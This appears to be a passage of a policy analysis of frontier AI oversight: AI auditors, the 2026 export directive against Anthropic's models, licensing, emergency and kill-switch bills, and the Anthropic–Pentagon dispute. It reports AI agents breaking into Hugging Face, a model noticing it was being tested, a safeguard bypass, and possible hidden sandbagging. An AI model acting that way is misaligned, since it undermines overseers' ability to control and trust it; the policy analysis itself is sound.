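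Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006. The agencies also misjudged house prices, so payment was only part of the cause.

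There is better evidence on how auditors' pay affects their reports, though it comes from factory pollution in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had somebody repeat a sample of their measurements. Auditors in the second group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory's pollution was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one helped.

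The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this approach. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as the researchers repeated measurements. But the developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill doesn't create a common fund, though it requires IVOs to disclose their funding. There might be only half a dozen very large developers, and an IVO with two of them as clients could lose half its income by upsetting one. That would make it hard for the IVO to be independent of the industry.

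Congress could fix this by charging developers a fee and letting the Under Secretary assign IVOs to them. This would remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark wanted, but that competition has little value if the government can't observe which IVO prevents more catastrophes. Such a law may be hard to pass. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board to assign credit rating agencies to new securities, but the final law replaced the board with a study, and the government never set up the board.

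An IVO would also have a reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard. It can keep the licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer failed to act. This protects honest IVOs, but might encourage IVOs to list every conceivable problem to avoid blame. People harmed in a catastrophe could rarely sue the IVO, because the bill makes it immune unless they prove that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

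### Too few people and weak tests

Section 5 would not require the largest developers to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one that could take on a client. If no organisation qualified, the requirement would never take effect. If only one qualified, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke its licence, because no other organisation could replace it.

Qualified people are scarce. Even the short Hugging Face investigation stretched its team of three. An organisation that assessed several developers continuously would need many more people who understand frontier models, and the developers want to hire the same people. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates public spending and programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

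Accounting firms could supply staff quickly. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Accountants know how to check records and controls, so they could do many compliance audits with help from technical specialists. They are much less suited to judging whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued on the same panel as Fiefia that lawmakers first need to decide what an AI audit should measure and against which standard. He suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Illinois requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.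 Financial auditors have had detailed standards for decades, but frontier AI has nothing comparable yet.

Schruers's objection is much stronger against having auditors judge risk than against having them check compliance. An auditor doesn't need an international standard to find out whether Alder ran the tests it promised to run. And if lawmakers wait for mature standards before requiring audits, few people will get the experience needed to write those standards.

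Immature tests can also create false confidence. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes stated during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves well in such a test might behave differently with customers, and a certificate based on the result could lead people to trust the model too much. California tries to limit this risk by requiring a public notice that its criteria for IVOs are not a state endorsement of any AI system. SB 813 also treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. The best protection is probably for auditors to state prominently what they could not see or test. AB 1405 and the FRONTIER Act both require auditors to include these limits in their reports.

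### Embedded evaluators

Yearly audits would be too slow for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents used the main message board for less than a week. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the leading developers. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord later that month also included a promise of outside auditors.

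An embedded evaluator could notice things that never reach a formal report. At OpenAI, someone who talked to several teams might have connected the warning signs in May with the server failure in July.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months can start to see things its way. US bank supervisors have long worked inside the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its failures, and his 2009 report found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks. Rotating evaluators between developers would reduce this danger, as would having somebody other than the developer choose and pay them.

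The evaluators would also need the right to publish their findings and warn the government without the developer's approval. Otherwise, they might learn far more than METR did about GPT-5 and still need the company's permission to tell anyone.

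## Who should be able to stop a model's release?

An evaluator's warning does little good unless somebody can act on it. In the United States, that is usually the developer, which can pause or cancel its own releases. The clearest exception is the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

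### The June directive

US export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never sent one as broad as the Anthropic directive.

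The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence power applies to a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the department's letter covered nearly every foreigner. The letter did not explain how military intelligence would use the models, and it had no end date.

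It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. That rule fits the transfer of model weights well, but a Fable 5 customer never receives the weights, only answers to questions sent over the internet. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

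The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because engineers can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government. It suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use hacking tools. That could justify controls on those answers, but it is a weak basis for stopping a foreign accountant from using the model for help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which there would have been little need for if the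 law already covered it.

The government did not publicly explain its reasons at the time. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown officials a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It warned that withdrawing models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. It also said that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily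 strong. If Anthropic is right, the department's own testers had a higher opinion of the safeguards than the order implied.

Even if Sacks's account is right, the order was poorly suited to the danger. A way to misuse Fable 5 would help an American criminal as much as a foreign one, and nothing in the directive stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, observes. The order also locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw. Commerce restricted foreigners' access because that is what export law lets it do.

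There is still a case for acting first. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, defends a fast, sweeping suspension as the cautious choice if officials believed a dangerous capability was reaching foreigners. They could judge the technical merits later. This seems reasonable for a few days, provided somebody then judges the merits and the company can see the evidence.

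### How Anthropic got its models back

The government lifted the last of the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic also promised to look for security risks proactively, to work with the government on security protocols for Mythos, Fable and future releases, and to report malicious activity, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

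Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). No statute sets up an approval process for AI models, but in practice the government had created one for a single company, and the two sides negotiated its terms while the company's best products were offline.

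The precedent is worrying partly because so few people had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Export control decisions are also exempt from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable 5's output is information that the government may not restrict in this way. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

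Just Security concludes that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except further private directives. Lawmakers have several alternatives.

### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes close. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill is weaker than a full licence because it requires testing but does not set a standard that a model must pass.

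The best argument for licensing is that some releases are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no later order can recover the copies, so objections are useful only before release. Licensing would also treat companies alike. Each would know before launch what it had to show, and an official could not single out one company's model three days after release.

The obvious drawback of requiring a review before release is delay. The US drug regulator aims to finish a standard review about ten months after accepting an application. OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A ten-month review would have delayed GPT-5.6 until long after its successor was ready. A review might take only a few weeks, but it would then find little more than voluntary testing does now.

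Fable 5 shows what such testing can miss. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and none found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. A licensing office with the same evidence would probably have approved the model. Amazon's researchers then found their narrower bypass, and the government acted on it within three days of the release.

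A licence would also need to cover the whole product, including its classifiers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and the danger to the public depends on the classifiers. If every change to a classifier needed fresh approval, Anthropic might have waited months to install the one that blocked Amazon's technique. But a developer that could make changes without approval could weaken its safeguards the day after getting a licence. Regulators could let developers strengthen safeguards freely and require approval only to weaken them, though some changes will do both, blocking more attacks of one kind and fewer of another.

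### Withdrawal after release in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, developers can release a general-purpose model without a licence, but they must meet certain duties. If those fail, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission would normally take other steps before doing this. It can demand documents, and if they are inadequate it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel can alert it to a specific risk. When an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also begin a structured dialogue with the developer, make any commitments the developer offers binding, and close the case.

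The dialogue resembles what happened between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, except that a statute provides for it. Developers generally have a right to be heard before the Commission acts, with at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is too urgent. They can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

Article 93 is vaguer about when withdrawal is justified. Its clause on reducing risk requires serious and substantiated concern, but its clause on withdrawal has no threshold of its own, so the Commission need only consider withdrawal necessary and appropriate. The article also has no time limit, and a developer might have to wait a long time for a court to overturn a bad decision.

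A company that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $270 million for the invented company Alder. That is a serious fine, but a company that expected to earn far more in Europe might be willing to pay it.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and set out the facts and main reasons in writing.

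The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A Secretary could therefore argue that the threshold is met today because the risk is already present, even if any disaster is years away. Congress should say whether the harm has to be close or only the risk.

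The Secretary can act before making the full finding by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must usually first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Alder on 1 March.

- Alder has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. It can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports it.
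- If Alder asks on 11 March, the Secretary must decide by 10 April.
- The provisional order expires on 15 April, 45 days after it began. If Alder had asked on 2 March, it would have expired by 8 April at the latest. The Secretary cannot simply issue another on the same facts.
- Before it expires, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires the full written finding. A final order issued on 15 April lasts 90 days, until 14 July.
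- The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, but needs a new finding based on current facts each time.

Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the imminent risk has passed. Congress must receive a copy within three days. Alder could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model or training a new one largely on its answers, because the order would normally cover those models too.

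Court review is the weakest part. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. After the final order, Alder could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which would have to move quickly. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Under that standard, the judge would mostly check whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation, and might uphold the order even if they would have decided differently.

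If the Secretary never issues a final order, the ordinary right to sue never arises. The June controls lasted 18 days. A future Secretary could switch off a model for 45 days, extract concessions and let the order lapse without a court ever deciding whether the Secretary had a good reason. A federal judge who blocks someone's conduct without first hearing from them can usually do so for only 14 days. Congress could let the government act on the first day but allow a quick court challenge after two weeks.

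Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Alder takes in about $25 million a day, so the maximum for one violation would be 40% of its daily revenue. For a developer that takes in $60 billion a year, or about $164 million a day, it would be 6%. A company that size might earn more by keeping its main model online and paying the fine. The criminal penalty is a stronger deterrent, because anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs a violation, could go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General could also get an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

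### Would section 8 have governed the June case?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

If section 8 had been law in June, Lutnick would still have made the decision, but he would have had to describe the dangerous conduct, state the conditions for lifting the order and identify any corrective action that would solve the problem. Anthropic would have learned at the start that it needed to block a particular technique. Lutnick could also have restricted Fable 5 and left Mythos 5 with its vetted partners, since the power can apply to particular users or uses.

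He might have struggled to justify a final order. The technique might have met the $1 billion threshold if it really did make a cyber weapon work, but it would have fallen far short if, as Anthropic maintained, it revealed only a few minor, known flaws.

But Lutnick could probably have avoided section 8 by giving the same reason he gave in the June letter, the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence users. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk does not include espionage. Anthropic could have cited Sacks's public comments to argue in court that the real reason was fear of a devastating cyberattack, but Sacks no longer held his White House post and the letter did not mention a catastrophe. So section 8 as drafted probably would have governed the June case only if the government had chosen to use it.

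This is a serious gap in a clause meant to prevent improvised orders. Congress could close it by making section 8 the only way to restrict a model because of what it can do, with a separate exception for actual exports, such as sending the weights abroad.

### A duty to keep an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act starts with whether a developer is technically able to shut its model down. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

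According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the act would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from processing new requests, cut off its users, reduce its computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down completely. They might also have to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps through the government's cybersecurity agency. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the company would carry it out without giving officials direct access to its servers.

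The triggers are much broader than section 8's. They include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. They also include unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The top fine is also higher. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts it at $20 million a day for violating an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations.

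Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, supports the bill because no current law guarantees that developers can shut their models down, Computer Weekly reported. Anthropic showed in June that it could do so within hours, but the model didn't resist and ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. An agent that has copied itself to somebody else's computer is harder to stop, and an untested shutdown switch may fail when it is needed.

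Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use such a bill quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would do only the minimum and stop competing on safety. The Hugging Face case supports his point about speed. The government could not have issued an order in time, because nobody knew which company to send it to until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, a week after the attack ended. Only OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents earlier.

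That makes federal orders less useful against runaway agents, but it strengthens the case for requiring developers to keep an off switch and watch their models closely enough to use it. Reason also compares the bill to the years-long approval process that it blames for holding back America's commercial drone industry. That comparison is a better argument against licensing than against the bill, because a company can build an off switch without delaying a release.

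The bill also might not cover the model that prompted it. As Anadolu describes the bill, it covers a system only if the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI's main model at Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype, so it might meet neither condition. A court might treat the prototype as part of a larger product, but Congress could avoid that dispute by covering internal models explicitly.

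Section 8, by contrast, covers internal use by any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But to invoke it, officials would have had to argue that an intrusion with no injuries showed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

| Power | Who decides | Internal models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | A licensing agency | Not covered unless the law also licenses internal use | Can prevent publication |
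| Article 93 | European Commission | Probably not covered before a company markets the model | Can stop further distribution in the EU, but not recover copies |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Secretary of Commerce | Covered | Can stop the developer's distribution, but not recover copies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Probably not covered if the model earns nothing | Cannot switch off copies that other people run |

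### The cost of getting it wrong

Blocking a safe model does harm. In June, vetted organisations using Mythos 5 to defend important software also lost access to it, even though the bypass concerned Fable 5. HEAL Security reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

A rough calculation shows when a temporary block might be worth it. Suppose Alder's model brings benefits of $9 billion a year. Blocking it for 45 days would cost about $1.1 billion. If officials fear that a newly discovered flaw could allow an attack causing $50 billion in damage during those 45 days, and the block would prevent it, blocking makes sense when the chance of the attack is above roughly 2%. (Older models would supply some of the same benefits in the meantime, so the true cost of blocking is lower and so is the necessary probability.)

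A licensing system that delayed ten models like this by 45 days each would cost about $11 billion a year, even if all ten were safe, while emergency orders cost nothing until someone issues one. This difference in cost favours emergency orders for models that stay on a developer's servers, if officials can learn of a danger before it does much harm. The argument is weaker for open weights, because the effects of a mistake might last for years.

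Officials would find these probabilities as hard to estimate as an IVO would, and they have reasons to exaggerate them. They would get more blame for a disaster they could have prevented than for benefits people never received. This bias is probably worse with licences, because fewer people notice when a model is withheld than when it is withdrawn. When the government withdrew Fable 5, its users noticed immediately and could complain. If a licensing office had refused it before release, hardly anyone outside Anthropic would have known what they were missing.

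### Expertise and political abuse

Whoever decides will need better technical advice than the June order seems to have been based on. Section 8 requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods, so a Secretary can avoid the requirement by publishing none. Even when an assessment is required, a provisional order can come first. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official.

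Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting one possible method, which would score each way around a model's safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Companies benefit from scores that let them keep selling their models, so the government shouldn't simply adopt their scale. But with even a crude public scale, Commerce would have had to explain why Fable 5 needed controls when, as Anthropic claimed, weaker models on sale could do the same thing.

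A public method would also make favouritism easier to see. The Commerce Department acted against a company that was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This does not prove retaliation, since Amazon's report gave officials a reason to look at Fable 5 and they lifted the controls in under three weeks. But a company that suspects retaliation needs a way to check, which an unexplained letter doesn't provide.

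The Kill Switch Act and section 8 both give the decision to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls this the catch in the Kill Switch Act, because the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch. A politically accountable official probably has to make the first decision in an emergency, but there is less reason for the same person to judge the appeal. Under section 8, the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary picks decides whether the Secretary's evidence was adequate.

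Days before the June letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models based on an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary, but section 8 does not require an outside assessment before an order. Requiring one before a final order would be practical because the Secretary would have up to 45 days to obtain it. An independent hearing officer would also help.

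None of this would do much to limit informal pressure. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company complied but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. Section 8's exclusivity clause might cover such a request if officials made it because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a developer that has just seen the government switch off a competitor's model has little reason to test the clause in court.

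## Can a government override a developer's limits on use?

Sometimes a government wants a model to do more than its developer allows. The main American case is a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The dispute was already in court when the Commerce Department's export directive took Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

### The contract and the ultimatum

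The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its terms of use allowed some things that Anthropic's ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites reports that Claude was part of the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

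In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

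Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch smoothly to another supplier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

On 27 February President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), neither post cited a legal authority. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, Anthropic received it the next day, and it became public on 5 March.

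### The government's legal tools

| Tool | Effect | Use against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | The department buys from a company whose terms it accepts | Used, and nobody disputes the right to do so |
| Procurement condition | Suppliers must accept a standard term to win a contract | Used from January 2026 |
| Order to stop federal use | Agencies drop the company's products | Used, then blocked in court |
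| Section 3252 of Title 10 | Excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems | Used, then struck down in court |
| Section 4713 of Title 41 | Excludes a supplier from the department's supply chain | Used and still in force |
| Defense Production Act | Makes a company accept government orders | Threatened only |

The government can also debar a contractor, or ban it from federal contracts for a time, but it must normally give the contractor notice and a chance to respond. The supply-chain laws let the government act faster. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers might sabotage military computers. Before using that section, the defense secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

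Section 3252 doesn't let the secretary dictate what contractors do outside the covered work. A company that sells boots to the army and uses Claude for its payroll poses no risk to a weapons system, but Hegseth's post would have made it choose between the army and Anthropic.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. How this would work for an AI model is unsettled. The simplest order would have been for the existing Claude Gov without the two limits. The Commerce Department's rules for such orders let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the limits were among those terms, and the government could have replied that the rule is about matters like price and payment.

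An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend, because the same rules generally let a company reject orders for a product it doesn't supply. Anthropic might also have claimed that the government was forcing it to build a model that expressed views the company rejected.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The case about section 3252 went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, and the one about section 4713 went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

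Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its power under section 3252. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she made her earlier order permanent, though Anthropic lost a separate claim that the president had violated the separation of powers.

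To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway. The government's whole written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael complained in the memo that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The memo was dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment.

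Other evidence made the security concern look doubtful. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the contract. By April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the section 4713 designation two to one on 25 September. Section 3252 is about what an "adversary" might do, whereas section 4713 covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that coverage depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well. It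 rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading section 4713 to also require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That seems the more natural reading, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage. Openly refusing to sell for certain uses is quite different from sabotage.

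The two rulings are legally compatible because they apply different statutes, but they treat some of the facts very differently. Steptoe reports that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Lin considered what seems to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

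The appeals court also gave weight to a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin examined a similar claim, that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. She found that the record did not show what the executive's concern was, and that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection. Her account is more convincing on these points. But the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and it deferred to him because national security was involved.

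For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies can still buy it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

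### The case for government control

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Unlike Amodei, a president who misuses a weapon can be voted out. The argument gets stronger if the military comes to depend on two or three AI developers, because their terms of use could then work like military policy.

A contractual limit can also be unclear in an emergency. Suppose missiles and aircraft are approaching a warship faster than its crew can approve each shot. The captain can't wait for Anthropic to decide whether letting Claude choose the targets counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company for an exception in real time. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage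 policy, but having to call for an exception during an emergency would be a serious problem.

Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. If that was true, the department would have lost little by accepting Anthropic's limits. But his statement also fits the department's claim that it was defending its right to decide.

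### Freedom to refuse

These arguments give the department good reasons to buy from somebody else. They don't show that Anthropic has to sell on the department's terms, or that the government may punish it for refusing. Anthropic had offered to leave quietly, and Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

The designation affected far more of Anthropic's business than the contract it ended. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. That is the company's own estimate, but a penalty close to that size would make other suppliers hesitate to criticise the Pentagon.

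The D.C. Circuit saw the department as reacting to a contract dispute. Such a dispute could plausibly explain why the department excluded Anthropic from Pentagon systems, but it can't easily explain why Hegseth also tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

### Is the model reliable enough?

Both sides argued that Claude is unreliable, but they drew opposite conclusions.

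Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. This is a bit like an aircraft manufacturer stating its plane's maximum load. The manufacturer knows more about when the product fails, even if the customer knows more about war. The surveillance limit depends less on technical knowledge. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was to the surveillance itself.

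The government argued that it could not trust a model it did not understand. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, which the Pentagon still buys.

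Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not do this. Once Claude is installed on the department's systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the two limits in the usage policy, so the department could have broken them without Anthropic knowing.

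The government's better argument was that Anthropic could secretly train future versions of its model to do badly at tasks it disapproved of. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, but they might miss a hidden flaw, especially if the model can detect when it is being tested. This risk is real, but it exists with any developer, and Anthropic's openness about its limits is, if anything, a reason to suspect it less.

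### What "lawful" leaves out

Anthropic also argued that existing law does not anticipate what AI makes possible. Government agencies can buy Americans' location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. An analyst might need days to reconstruct one person's life from these records, while a model could do it for millions of people. Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, but some surveillance of this kind might be lawful.

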